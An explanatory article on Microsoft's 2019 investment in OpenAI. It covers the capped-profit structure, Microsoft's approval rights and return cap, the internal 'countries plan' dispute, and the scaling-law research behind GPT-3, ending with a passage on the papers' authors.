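# Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI, the exclusive GPT-3 license, and the dispute over them inside OpenAI

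## OpenAI before the Microsoft deal

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company that began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in it and became its exclusive provider of cloud computing. In September 2020 Microsoft took an exclusive license to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Three months later seven senior staff resigned to found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's chief rivals.

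The people involved still disagree about how much the Microsoft deals had to do with the resignations, and most of them have a stake in the answer. Some now run OpenAI or Anthropic. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, has sued both OpenAI and Microsoft, and many of the internal documents now public are exhibits his side selected to support its case.

### A nonprofit with a billion-dollar pledge

OpenAI's founders included Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted their launch statement, which gave the goal as advancing digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They argued that a lab with no investors to repay could focus on how its work affected people. They also wanted AI to be spread as widely and evenly as safety allowed.

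OpenAI appeared to have enough money. Musk, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services and others committed $1 billion, and the lab expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years, according to the Lifeboat Foundation (2015).

The nonprofit form also helped with hiring. In a 2026 New Yorker investigation of Altman, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported that Altman told early recruits OpenAI would remain a pure nonprofit, and that programmers took significant pay cuts to work there. The articles of incorporation made benefiting humanity a legal duty. Some staff had therefore accepted lower salaries to work at a nonprofit before OpenAI changed its structure.

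### Models, weights and compute

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. A good enough predictor can answer questions, summarize a document or write code. A model's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers it learns during training. Engineers train it by running it on an enormous body of text and adjusting the weights slightly whenever a prediction is wrong.

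All of this takes arithmetic, and the amount grows with the size of the model and the quantity of text. The computing power involved is usually called compute, and it is measured in operations or processor time. Most of it comes from GPUs, chips first designed for computer graphics. A lab that does not own enough GPUs rents time on them, usually from a cloud provider such as Microsoft's Azure or Amazon Web Services.

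Anyone who has a model's weights can run, copy and modify the model. A developer can instead sell access through an API, a paid online service. Customers send text and receive output, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They can use the model only as long as the developer allows it, whereas someone who has the weights can in practice keep using it without permission.

### The 2018 charter

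In 2018 OpenAI published a charter, a short statement of the principles it would follow in its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a loose economic test, since "highly" and "most" are open to interpretation. That looseness would matter commercially, because OpenAI later said it intended to license only its pre-AGI technology to Microsoft.

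Insiders came to call the charter's most unusual passage the merge-and-assist clause. In it, OpenAI said it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" got close to AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The specifics would be set in case-by-case agreements, but OpenAI gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

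OpenAI did not name anyone to judge whether a rival was value-aligned or had a better-than-even chance of success. The charter also does not mention merging. A year later, OpenAI described the same commitment as a willingness to merge with a value-aligned organization, even if its investors then received little or nothing. The difference turned out to be important. A lab can assist a rival in many ways, but if the natural way is to merge, a shareholder or partner who can block mergers can also stop the lab from keeping its promise.

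Two other commitments in OpenAI's 2018 charter favored spending. OpenAI wrote that it anticipated "needing to marshal substantial resources to fulfill our mission", and it undertook to minimize conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit. It also held that safety and policy advocacy would not be enough by themselves, and that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". OpenAI had thus publicly disclosed its need for money. It also warned in the charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing over time, which already limited what "open" meant.

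Dario Amodei, the researcher who later led the walkout, cared particularly about the charter. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin wrote in a 2026 Wall Street Journal article, republished by To Vima, that Amodei was annoyed to hear Brockman discuss the charter on a podcast when Brockman had contributed less to it than Amodei had.

### Why donations ran short

The 2015 budget assumed modest computing needs, but by 2017 OpenAI needed far more. Court documents that GeekWire examined include a request from that summer for 10,000 servers with the latest GPUs to train a system that could beat the best human players at one video game, Dota 2. Until then, OpenAI had relied on discounted or donated cloud time from Amazon and then Microsoft, but no supplier would give away computing on this scale for long.

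Musk, the lab's principal financial supporter, left the board in February 2018. He and the other founders had negotiated over a for-profit structure in 2017. According to OpenAI, Musk agreed that such a structure was necessary, and the talks ended only when OpenAI refused to give him full control. Musk, by contrast, alleges in his lawsuit that OpenAI and Altman abandoned the nonprofit mission.

OpenAI lost its largest donor when he left, but this probably only hastened a funding shortage that was coming anyway. In March 2019 OpenAI wrote that it would need to invest "billions of dollars in upcoming years" in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. Even if paid in full, the original pledge would have provided only $1 billion.

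According to Farrow and Marantz, Altman told US intelligence officials in the summer of 2017 that China had begun an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. When pressed for evidence, he replied, "I've heard things." He later promised to send one official evidence but never did. Altman says he does not recall describing China's efforts in exactly that way.

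### The countries plan

That autumn, an ethics and policy adviser whom Amodei had hired gave OpenAI's leaders a presentation on how a nonprofit lab might coordinate between AI companies and the US government, with some form of international coordination as the eventual aim. Hagey and Jin report that Brockman drew a fundraising idea from it, which was that OpenAI could sell AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers of the United Nations Security Council, which include Russia and China, so as not to destabilize the world order. Amodei considered this tantamount to treason and thought about quitting.

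Five people told Kevin Roose that Brockman and Sutskever had conceived of an auction among governments for rights to OpenAI's future AGI, an idea that became known inside the lab as the countries plan. They reasoned that AGI would matter so much to national security that states would sooner or later take it from any private company, so OpenAI might as well be paid in advance and use the money to build it. Roose described the plan in The Atlantic in September 2026, after interviewing more than 150 people for a book. 龙 summarized the article in Chinese in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*.

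Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described Brockman's goal less charitably to Farrow and Marantz. He said it was to "set up, basically, a prisoner's dilemma", in which every nation had to contribute because not contributing would be dangerous. (In a prisoner's dilemma, each party acts in its own interest and all of them end up worse off.) On this account, governments would pay because they feared being left behind.

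In December 2017 Amodei emailed his objections to Brockman, Sutskever and other executives. He argued that the plan would intensify an arms race it ought to reduce, could lead to human rights abuses, and would destroy OpenAI's moral legitimacy. He insisted that OpenAI should be optimizing for the benefit of humanity. 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), another Chinese account of Roose's article, adds two points: that OpenAI might lose control over how different governments used AGI, and that a lab that traded future access for funding now would struggle to show that it still served everyone.

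An OpenAI spokesperson told The Atlantic that the company had never considered selling AGI to any country, though it had briefly considered whether to become an international cooperative project. OpenAI had earlier told The New Yorker that people had at most "batted around" high-level ideas for encouraging cooperation between nations, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders against*. Brockman has said that he was not serious.

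The denial is hard to accept as a full account. Clark and Amodei now help run a competitor, so what they say about OpenAI today deserves skepticism. But Amodei wrote his email three years before that competitor existed, and people do not usually send executives a written moral protest against a passing joke. Farrow and Marantz also relied on documents from the time, and reported that executives had raised the approach with at least one potential donor. Both sides may be describing the same discussions in different words. Selling governments early access to AGI is not quite "selling AGI", so a spokesperson could deny the sale without denying an auction of access.

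Reporters also differ on how the plan ended. Roose writes that OpenAI shelved it because Microsoft invested, while Farrow and Marantz write that executives dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. The second account fits the dates better, at least if the plan ended within a few months. In January 2018 a Microsoft executive told Altman that he could hardly find anyone inside Microsoft to sponsor a bigger OpenAI deal, and Microsoft didn't invest the billion dollars until a year and a half later.

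### The capped-profit company

OpenAI decided to take private investment but cap investors' returns. By March 2018, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had heard of plans for a commercial arm, and he wondered in an email to colleagues whether the big donors knew. On March 11, 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company, a hybrid of a for-profit and a nonprofit.

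The LP stood for limited partnership, a structure in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners put in money or work and share in the returns. The original nonprofit was the general partner, and its board controlled the company. Investors and employees were the limited partners. Each investor negotiated a maximum return in advance, which for first-round investors was at most 100 times their investment. Anything the company earned beyond what it owed the limited partners would belong to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, this surplus would be orders of magnitude larger than the limited partners' share.

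Several rules were supposed to keep the mission ahead of the money:

- All investors and employees signed agreements that the company's obligation to the charter came first, even if that cost them some or all of their stake.
- Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the company at any one time.
- Where the interests of the limited partners and the mission might conflict, including over payouts, only directors without a stake could vote.

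These rules all depended on the board, which in March 2019 had eight members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for the company. The other five did not, though some had ties to it. Hoffman's charitable foundation was one of the first investors, alongside the venture firm Khosla Ventures. Holden Karnofsky, who objected that the new structure undervalued the nonprofit, was married to Amodei's sister Daniela. The design also depended on limited partners supplying money without gaining a say in the company's direction, which Microsoft's approval rights would test within months.

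OpenAI said at the time that its daily work would not change. It had about 100 employees working on capabilities, safety and policy. It believed it could create the most value by "focusing exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". It hoped to wait until it had built safe AGI before working out how to earn a return, but eighteen months later it was licensing GPT-3.

### The people

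- Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI while at the start-up incubator Y Combinator and was its chief executive by March 2019.
- Greg Brockman, a co-founder and an early employee of the payments company Stripe, was OpenAI's chairman and chief technology officer in 2019.
- Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and deep-learning researcher from Google, was its chief scientist.
- Dario Amodei, who trained in biophysics, joined from Google in 2016, directed research and led the teams behind GPT-2 and GPT-3. He now runs Anthropic.
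- Daniela Amodei, his sister, also came from Stripe. She managed engineers and recruiting, and for a time co-led the language-model project.
- Jack Clark was OpenAI's policy director and left with the Amodeis.
- Jared Kaplan, a physics professor, led research on scaling laws, which describe how models improve as they grow. According to Roose, it was Kaplan who suggested that the safety-minded staff start a company of their own.
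- Satya Nadella has been Microsoft's chief executive since 2014.
- Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, made the case for the investment with Nadella.

### Timeline, 2015 to January 2021

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| December 11, 2015 | The founders announce OpenAI as a nonprofit, with $1 billion in pledges. |
| Mid-2016 | Dario Amodei joins. |
| November 2016 | OpenAI and Microsoft announce a first, much smaller cloud partnership. |
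| Autumn 2017 | OpenAI's leaders discuss the countries plan. |
| December 2017 | Amodei objects to the plan by email. |
| February 2018 | Musk leaves the board. |
| 2018 | OpenAI publishes its charter. |
| March 11, 2019 | OpenAI announces the capped-profit company. |
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion and becomes the exclusive cloud provider. |
| November 2019 | Altman tells the board that Amodei, newly promoted to vice president of research, will report directly to him. |
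| 2020 | OpenAI releases GPT-3, at first to selected customers in a private test. |
| September 2020 | Microsoft takes an exclusive license to GPT-3. |
| December 2020 | Amodei and six colleagues announce their resignations at a staff meeting. |
| Around January 2021 | Nearly a dozen employees besides the Amodei siblings have now left, and the founders are setting up Anthropic. |

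## What Microsoft's billion dollars bought

Microsoft and OpenAI announced their deal on July 22, 2019, in a joint press release and a short blog post by Brockman. The companies disclosed the sum and described the partnership in general terms, but did not say how much Microsoft could earn, how long the agreement would run, or which of OpenAI's decisions would need Microsoft's consent. Much of what is now known about the terms came out only in 2026, through Musk's lawsuit.

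Microsoft signed an investment agreement with OpenAI LP, the new capped-profit company, and a Joint Development and Collaboration Agreement that also bound the nonprofit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers summarized both contracts in her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* and cited them as exhibits. Neither is in The Verge's list of trial exhibits released up to May 1, 2026, which Techyes reposted. Outsiders therefore know the terms from descriptions in the judge's order, an internal OpenAI memo, and executives' sworn testimony.

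The judge's summary is the most trustworthy source because it sets out facts that the two sides largely did not dispute. The memo and most of the emails are weaker evidence because Musk's side chose which to file. The trial did not settle what the deal meant for OpenAI's mission. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

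| Term | What the companies said in July 2019 | What court files added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money | $1 billion | An option for a second $1 billion |
| Return | Capped, at a level OpenAI would not disclose | At most $20 billion |
| Cloud | Microsoft becomes OpenAI's exclusive provider | The exclusivity covers the nonprofit too |
| Supercomputer | Joint work on new Azure technology | Microsoft builds a machine to train OpenAI's models |
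| Licensing | Microsoft is "preferred partner" for pre-AGI technology | A one-year exclusive license to one model |
| Governance | The right to one seat on the nonprofit's board | Approval rights over Major Decisions |

### Cash that came back as cloud spending

Reporters asked whether the $1 billion was money or free computing. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft teams up with OpenAI in new $1B artificial intelligence partnership* (2019) reports that Brockman called it a "cash investment" on Hacker News, a programmers' forum. A Microsoft spokesperson told GeekWire the same day that none of it was in Azure credits (prepaid cloud time), but would not give further details. Four years later, two people familiar with the arrangements told Fortune (2023) that much of the investment's value had come as Azure computing, which seems to conflict with the 2019 statements.

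Altman told the New York Times that OpenAI would spend most of the money on computing power, which it had just agreed to buy from Microsoft. Nadella told the same newspaper that much of the billion would return to Microsoft, and that payment could stretch over a decade or more, according to a post titled *Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI*. So Microsoft probably paid in cash and got most of it back as cloud revenue.

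The form of payment still mattered. OpenAI could pay researchers with cash, which it could not do with credits. For Microsoft, the real cost was lower than the headline. Suppose OpenAI spent $800 million of the billion on Azure, and supplying that computing cost Microsoft $500 million. Microsoft would then be out of pocket by $700 million. (These figures are invented, as neither company gave a breakdown.)

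OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in the 2017 tax year, about a quarter of its total spending. At that rate a billion dollars would have lasted more than 120 years, so OpenAI was clearly planning to use far more computing power. The sum was modest for Microsoft, which had more than $100 billion in cash, according to Dina Bass's Bloomberg report in Fortune, *Microsoft Invests $1 Billion in Partnership With Elon Musk's OpenAI* (2019).

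In exchange, Microsoft got what the summary-judgment order calls a convertible limited partnership interest, a share in the partnership's profits that the holder can convert into another kind of stake under agreed conditions. GeekWire found in the court files that the deal also included an option for a second billion dollars. Such an option lets an investor see the first results before committing more.

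### The cloud and the supercomputer

In the blog post, OpenAI (2019) said Microsoft would become its "exclusive cloud provider". Until then, OpenAI had moved between suppliers. It left Amazon for Azure in 2016, and when Microsoft's cloud executives refused to supply servers for the Dota 2 project in 2017, it took that work to Google. In early 2018, while Microsoft was hesitating over a bigger deal, a Microsoft executive noticed that OpenAI's people had been "across the lake", where Amazon has its headquarters. Scott worried that OpenAI would "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and disparage Azure on the way out. Once OpenAI had agreed to exclusivity, it could no longer credibly threaten to leave for Amazon.

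According to the order, the exclusivity applied to the nonprofit as well as the company. OpenAI had moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the company after creating it, but if the contract had bound only the company, OpenAI could have shifted a project back to the nonprofit and rented computers elsewhere. Microsoft probably wanted to prevent that.

Microsoft also agreed to build a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models. An ordinary cloud customer rents machines that don't need to work closely together. Training a very large model requires thousands of GPUs connected closely enough to work on the same calculation, and in 2019 a lab couldn't buy such a system as a standard product. Brockman told Bass that OpenAI chose Microsoft because it was excited about "Azure's supercomputing roadmap".

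Microsoft would keep what it learned from improving Azure and could sell the resulting technology to its other customers. In the press release, it said the improvements would also help other developers build AI applications (Microsoft, 2019).

Nadella testified in 2026 that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and had to divert scarce computing power from its own AI teams. GeekWire reported that he called the decision to invest a "one-way door". He had an interest in stressing the risk, since Musk was accusing Microsoft of profiting from a betrayed charity. But the shortage was real, and it left Microsoft's own researchers with less computing power. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the first supercomputer Microsoft built for it.

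### From "preferred partner" to an exclusive license

Brockman wrote in OpenAI's blog post that the obvious way to pay for computing was to build a product, but that doing so would change the lab's focus. OpenAI would instead license some of its pre-AGI technologies, with Microsoft as its "preferred partner" for commercializing them. That vague term suggests that Microsoft would get the first chance to license them, but it does not obviously commit OpenAI to license anything.

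Brockman encouraged this reading. When Jeremy Kahn asked him about the deal for Fortune's *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (2019), he answered that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology" and would refuse any license that went against its mission.

According to the order, the collaboration agreement gave Microsoft an exclusive license to commercialize one of OpenAI's models for one year. During that year, OpenAI could not make the model open source, meaning it could not publish it for anyone to run and modify. Brockman's statement is perhaps true if read narrowly, since OpenAI had no obligation to license any particular model if it could choose which one. But it did have to license one model to Microsoft, which someone reading the interview in 2019 would not have guessed.

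The ban on open-sourcing deserves more attention than it got, because OpenAI agreed to withhold a model for a commercial reason. It had said in its charter that safety concerns would reduce what it published, but it had not mentioned commercial ones. The concession was small, since it covered one model for one year and left OpenAI free to publish its other work. Microsoft took its exclusive license to GPT-3 fourteen months after the announcement.

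### Who would decide that AGI had arrived

OpenAI offered Microsoft only pre-AGI technology, which helped make the cap on returns effective. A company with a commercial license to AGI could have collected much of the surplus meant for the nonprofit by selling its own products, even if the return on its investment was tightly capped.

The limit depended on how AGI was defined, and OpenAI was using two definitions. In the charter, AGI meant systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In the blog post about the deal, Brockman described a system that could master a field to world-expert level, and more fields than any one human, like a tool with the combined skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. A system that did most office jobs better and more cheaply than people, but wasn't a world expert in anything, would count as AGI under the charter's definition but not under Brockman's.

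The companies did not say in 2019 who would decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. GeekWire reported that under the terms in force before a renegotiation in October 2025, the decision belonged to OpenAI's board, which was the nonprofit's board, and a declaration of AGI would have cut Microsoft off from future models. In the August 2018 term sheet for OpenAI LP, which Techyes quotes, OpenAI told prospective investors that the directors' duties flowed "exclusively to the Nonprofit, not to the Limited Partners", so the directors had no legal duty to protect Microsoft's investment.

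On paper this was remarkable for Microsoft to accept, because OpenAI could in theory have declared AGI early to escape a license it regretted. Microsoft's executives probably thought the possibility too remote to bargain over. Harry Shum, who led the company's AI research, had told colleagues in early 2018 that he had visited OpenAI a year earlier and seen no sign of an immediate breakthrough in AGI. Leading experts' estimates of the time to human-level AI ranged from decades to more than a century, according to SiliconANGLE.

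The limit would also have been hard for OpenAI to use. A declaration would have stopped the supply of new models without recovering those Microsoft already had. It would have antagonized the lab's main investor and only cloud provider when OpenAI most needed computing power. Microsoft could also have challenged it in court because the definition was so loose. The companies later gave the decision to an independent panel, and in 2026 they dropped the clause.

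### Major Decisions and the 85 percent

Microsoft's investment came with approval rights that neither company mentioned in 2019. According to an internal OpenAI memo from June of that year, which GeekWire found among the exhibits, these rights covered "Major Decisions", including changes to OpenAI's structure, distributions to partners, and any merger or dissolution.

The partnership agreement required approval from a majority of the limited partners, with votes weighted by how much money each had contributed. Microsoft's share was 85%. If $1 billion is 85% of the total, then:

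- the total is $1 billion ÷ 0.85, or about $1.18 billion;
- all the other limited partners together contributed about $176 million;
- a majority is anything over about $588 million.

Microsoft's contribution exceeded the amount needed for a majority by more than $400 million, while the others' combined contributions were less than a third of what a majority required. Microsoft alone could therefore approve or block any Major Decision. To outvote it, the others would have had to contribute over $820 million more. If Microsoft had exercised its option on the second billion and nobody else had added anything, its share would have risen to 92%.

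Microsoft could approve or refuse a merger but could not order one, because the nonprofit was the general partner and ran the company. Microsoft's 85% of the contributions let it control the vote even if it owned less than half of OpenAI LP. Brockman told Kahn that Microsoft owned a "significant but not majority" stake. The stake was probably smaller than Microsoft's share of the contributions because employees were also limited partners, and they had put in work instead of money.

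Michael Wetter, a corporate development executive at Microsoft, said in a deposition that the company had no board seat and "zero voting rights". He added, "We have no role, to be super clear." But he also testified that Microsoft's approval rights covered OpenAI's later conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

Wetter's statements are consistent if the first was about the board. OpenAI's directors chose the chief executive and ran the organization, and Microsoft had no vote on the board. Brockman and a Microsoft spokesperson both confirmed in July 2019 that Microsoft could appoint one director, but it had not done so. The board did not consult Microsoft when it fired Altman in November 2023. However, the limited partners voted separately on a short list of major questions, and Microsoft's vote decided the result, so "zero voting rights"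 is misleading as a description of anything beyond its place on the board.

Under cross-examination at trial, Wetter acknowledged that Microsoft had at one point contributed 98% of the for-profit entity's capital and held effective approval rights over major transactions, according to GeekWire. Musk's lawyers argued that this amounted to control. Wetter also said that Microsoft had never rejected a request. That is weak evidence of restraint, because an executive who knows that a partner can say no will usually find out what the partner wants before asking, and drop the proposals that would fail.

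Less than a year earlier, in its 2018 term sheet, OpenAI had advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" and said it could reinvest all its cash flow without any obligation to them. OpenAI now needed Microsoft's consent for distributions and mergers. Microsoft's right to block mergers conflicted directly with the merge-and-assist clause, since Microsoft had a large commercial interest in refusing. Amodei's discovery of this provision became part of the dispute inside OpenAI.

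### A cap of $20 billion

OpenAI's first investors could earn up to 100 times their money. Microsoft invested after that round, and OpenAI would not tell Kahn what Microsoft's limit was. According to the order, Microsoft had rights to profits of up to $20 billion, or 20 times its investment. In January 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected a $92 billion return on all the company's investments in OpenAI, according to a document reported by GeekWire. This supports the $20 billion figure, because $92 billion is exactly the sum of the initial caps on the three rounds up to then ($20 billion, $12 billion and $60 billion).

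Suppose OpenAI LP became very profitable and Microsoft's share of the payouts on its first billion came to $3 billion a year. After six years and eight months, Microsoft would have received $20 billion, and the payouts on that investment would stop. On the first investors' terms, they could have continued to $100 billion, which would take more than 33 years. Twenty times the investment is still a large return. If the whole $20 billion arrived ten years after the investment, Microsoft would have earned about 35% a year.

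Microsoft's $20 billion was only part of what the partners had to receive before any residual returns went to the nonprofit. The cap for OpenAI LP as a whole was "north of $250 billion". The nonprofit would get no residual returns if the company distributed $100 billion in profits, and less than $50 billion if it distributed $300 billion.

Outside investors account for only a small part of the $250 billion. Microsoft's $20 billion, plus at most 100 times the other partners' $176 million, comes to less than $38 billion. The rest was presumably for employees' stakes and perhaps for later investors.

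OpenAI had said publicly in March 2019 that it expected the surplus to be orders of magnitude larger than the partners' share. Two orders of magnitude above $250 billion is $25 trillion, more than a quarter of the world's annual economic output at the time. The claim makes sense only if OpenAI builds AGI and sells it to most of the world.

In an email on July 14, 2019, eight days before the announcement, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, pointed out that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies. She was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic", but considered the cap Altman's decision.

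She was probably thinking of Microsoft's $20 billion, since only a few dozen companies in the world were worth more than $250 billion in 2019. Her comparison is slightly unfair to OpenAI, because Microsoft might have had to wait many years for its $20 billion, which would make it worth less than a present market value of the same amount. But her main point holds, because investors very rarely make 20 times their money on a billion-dollar investment. In almost any ordinary future, the cap would never take effect.

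OpenAI could reply that it had designed the cap for a future with AGI. It told Kahn that AGI was certain to be worth many times the cap, so most of the value would go to humanity. Both views are reasonable. The cap would redirect an enormous amount of money if OpenAI built AGI, but little or nothing if it became only a very successful software company. In that case, the nonprofit would have given up its staff and technology for a surplus it never received.

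Hood also noted that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far more from Azure than from any capped return. The cap applied only to Microsoft's profits as an investor, not to what OpenAI paid for computing or what Microsoft earned from products built on licensed models. If OpenAI spent $5 billion a year on Azure for ten years, Microsoft would receive $50 billion in revenue, none of which would count toward the $20 billion cap. Microsoft and OpenAI removed the caps in the 2025 restructuring.

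### Why Microsoft paid

Eighteen months before the deal, Microsoft's executives were unenthusiastic about OpenAI, which they were weighing as a customer that wanted a discount. Scott complained in early 2018 that OpenAI was treating the company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Jason Zander, another executive, had written during the Dota 2 talks that he wanted the publicity for Azure but would not "take a complete bath" to get it.

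Scott testified that over dinner later in 2018, Altman told him about the capped-profit structure, which Scott found "surprising and interesting", and about a planned $500 million funding round. Scott also learned that Hoffman, who sat on Microsoft's board, was investing. He said he had been thinking of Hoffman, not Musk, when he wondered in March 2018 whether OpenAI's donors knew of its commercial plans.

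By June 2019 Scott was frightened of Google. He explained why in a June 12 email to Nadella and Gates, which is public, with heavy redactions, as Nadella and Scott's *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019). Scott admitted that he had been wrong to be dismissive when AI labs were competing at "game-playing stunts". The labs had since used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily reproduce.

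Scott's main example was BERT, a language model that Google had built and described publicly. Although Microsoft could copy the design, it needed about six months to train the large version, which had 340 million weights, because its infrastructure was inadequate. Google had finished at least six months before Microsoft began to catch up, so by Scott's count Google had a year to put BERT into its products and move on to bigger models. He could already see the results in a 10-percentage-point jump in one measure of how well Google Search answered questions, and in Gmail's auto-complete, which was "getting scarily good". He judged that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning.

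Nadella forwarded the email to Hood that evening, calling it a very good explanation of why he wanted to do the deal and why Microsoft's infrastructure staff would then have to deliver. The email became public in 2024 through an antitrust case against Google, and Confino (2024) and other journalists reported on it. It is unusually good evidence because Scott wrote it privately before the investment and Musk's lawyers had no part in its release.

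Scott and Hood then asked Microsoft's board to approve the $1 billion investment. In their confidential memo, GeekWire reported, Scott wrote that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" Google's results, and that gaps in its experience and talent would make a program of its own "time-consuming and risky". He also wanted what he called a "frontier AI workload" on Azure. Google's engineers learned what to build because its researchers were constantly asking them for machines that did not exist yet. Microsoft had no such customer in-house, but OpenAI would be one. This explains why the two contracts combined an investment with a supercomputer. Scott was trying to persuade the board and had reason to make the alternative sound bad, but the memo is consistent with what he had written to Nadella and Gates.

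In a 2025 interview reported by Fortune (2025), Nadella recalled Gates telling him, "Yeah, you're going to burn this billion dollars." Nadella connected this with OpenAI's being a nonprofit. In his deposition he described a different objection, that Gates was "wanting us to just do our own", meaning that Microsoft should build its AI in-house. Gates may well have held both views. The second was more serious, because Microsoft could afford to lose a billion dollars but might have been badly hurt by failing to develop its own expertise.

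Nadella and Scott made the decision, according to Nadella's deposition. They had concluded that OpenAI's work on transformers, the type of neural network behind its GPT models, was more promising than other approaches. Nadella conceded at trial that Microsoft had been handing much of its core development to an outside lab and "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". He said he therefore wanted access to the intellectual property the partnership produced, and wanted Microsoft to keep building its own knowledge too.

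## The computing power behind GPT-3 and who asked for it

Dario Amodei argued for using computing power on this scale about two years before Microsoft agreed to supply it. In 2017 he wrote a 26-page internal essay called "Big Blob of Compute". According to 龙's summary of Roose's article, he argued there that machine intelligence is essentially a function of scale, so larger models are smarter. According to the same summary, the essay steered OpenAI toward large language models.

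Amodei himself remembers a broader argument. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), that the essay was not about language models in particular. OpenAI was also working on robots and video games at the time, and some researchers treated reasoning as a separate problem. Amodei's claim was that clever new techniques hardly matter next to about seven basics:

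- the amount of raw compute;
- the quantity of data;
- the quality and breadth of the data;
- the length of training;
- a training goal that a model can keep getting better at however large it grows, such as predicting the next word;
- two technical measures that keep the arithmetic stable.

A lab needs more compute to train a bigger model, train for longer or use more data, so anyone at OpenAI who believed the essay would have wanted a great deal of compute.

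The breadth of the data mattered too. Amodei recalls that GPT-1, which OpenAI trained on a narrow range of literary text, did not generalize well to other kinds of writing. For GPT-2, the lab collected web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, and the model did things nobody had trained it to do. When given a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the pattern, which amounts to a crude linear regression.

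Even so, Amodei, one of the lab's strongest believers in scale, says he was unsure when he first saw the scaling results in 2019, the year of the Microsoft deal. He recalls putting the chance that scaling would lead to something like a "country of geniuses in a data center" at perhaps 50%. He said this seven years later, as head of a company built on the same bet, and may not remember his doubts correctly. His dates are slightly off, since he says GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote the essay, which would put it in 2018.

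### From a hunch to a formula

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea by measuring how loss changes as models get larger. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives probability p to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p, and researchers average this over a large body of text. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. A model that gives the right token a 5% chance has a loss of about 3.

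Loss turned out to fall along a smooth curve called a power law as model size, data or compute grew, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Details such as the depth or width of the network made little difference. For model size, the law is

L(N) ∝ N^(−0.076)

where L is the loss and N is the number of weights, assuming that data and training time are not holding the model back. The exponent appears in a later survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). It means that doubling the size of a model lowers its loss by about 5%, and that making it ten times larger lowers the loss by 16%, since 10^(−0.076) ≈ 0.84.

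GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and GPT-3 had 175 billion, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), so GPT-3 was about 117 times larger. The formula predicts that its loss would be 30% lower. If GPT-2's loss were 3, a figure invented for illustration, GPT-3's would be 2.1. GPT-2 would then typically give the right word a probability of about 5%, and GPT-3 would give it about 12%. To cut the loss in half, a lab would need a model about 9,100 times larger.

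These returns are poor by most standards but predictable. A lab could train a few small models, fit a line to their results, and estimate a giant model's loss before paying to train it. The formula gives only the loss, though, so the lab still had to train the giant model to learn what it could do.

The law for data has a slightly larger exponent, 0.095, so doubling the data reduces the loss more than doubling the model's size. This means the data can grow more slowly than the model without limiting its performance. Kaplan and colleagues therefore recommended training very large models on relatively little data and stopping well before the loss leveled off.

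This advice suited a lab with access to an enormous machine, but it went too far. DeepMind's Chinchilla, a 2022 model that outperformed GPT-3, had only 70 billion weights but learned from 1.34 trillion tokens, or about 19 per weight, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3. Large training runs were still needed, as Chinchilla's took almost twice as many operations as GPT-3's.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan et al.) was published in January 2020, six months after the Microsoft deal, so it cannot be the reason either company signed. It is relevant to the later decision to use so much of the new supercomputer's time on one language model.

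### Whose names are on the papers

Four of the ten people who wrote the scaling-laws paper later co-founded Anthropic: Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei. Kaplan and McCandlish led the research. Brown was also the lead author of the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Its 31 authors include the same four people and two other Anthropic co-founders, Jack Clark and Benjamin Mann.

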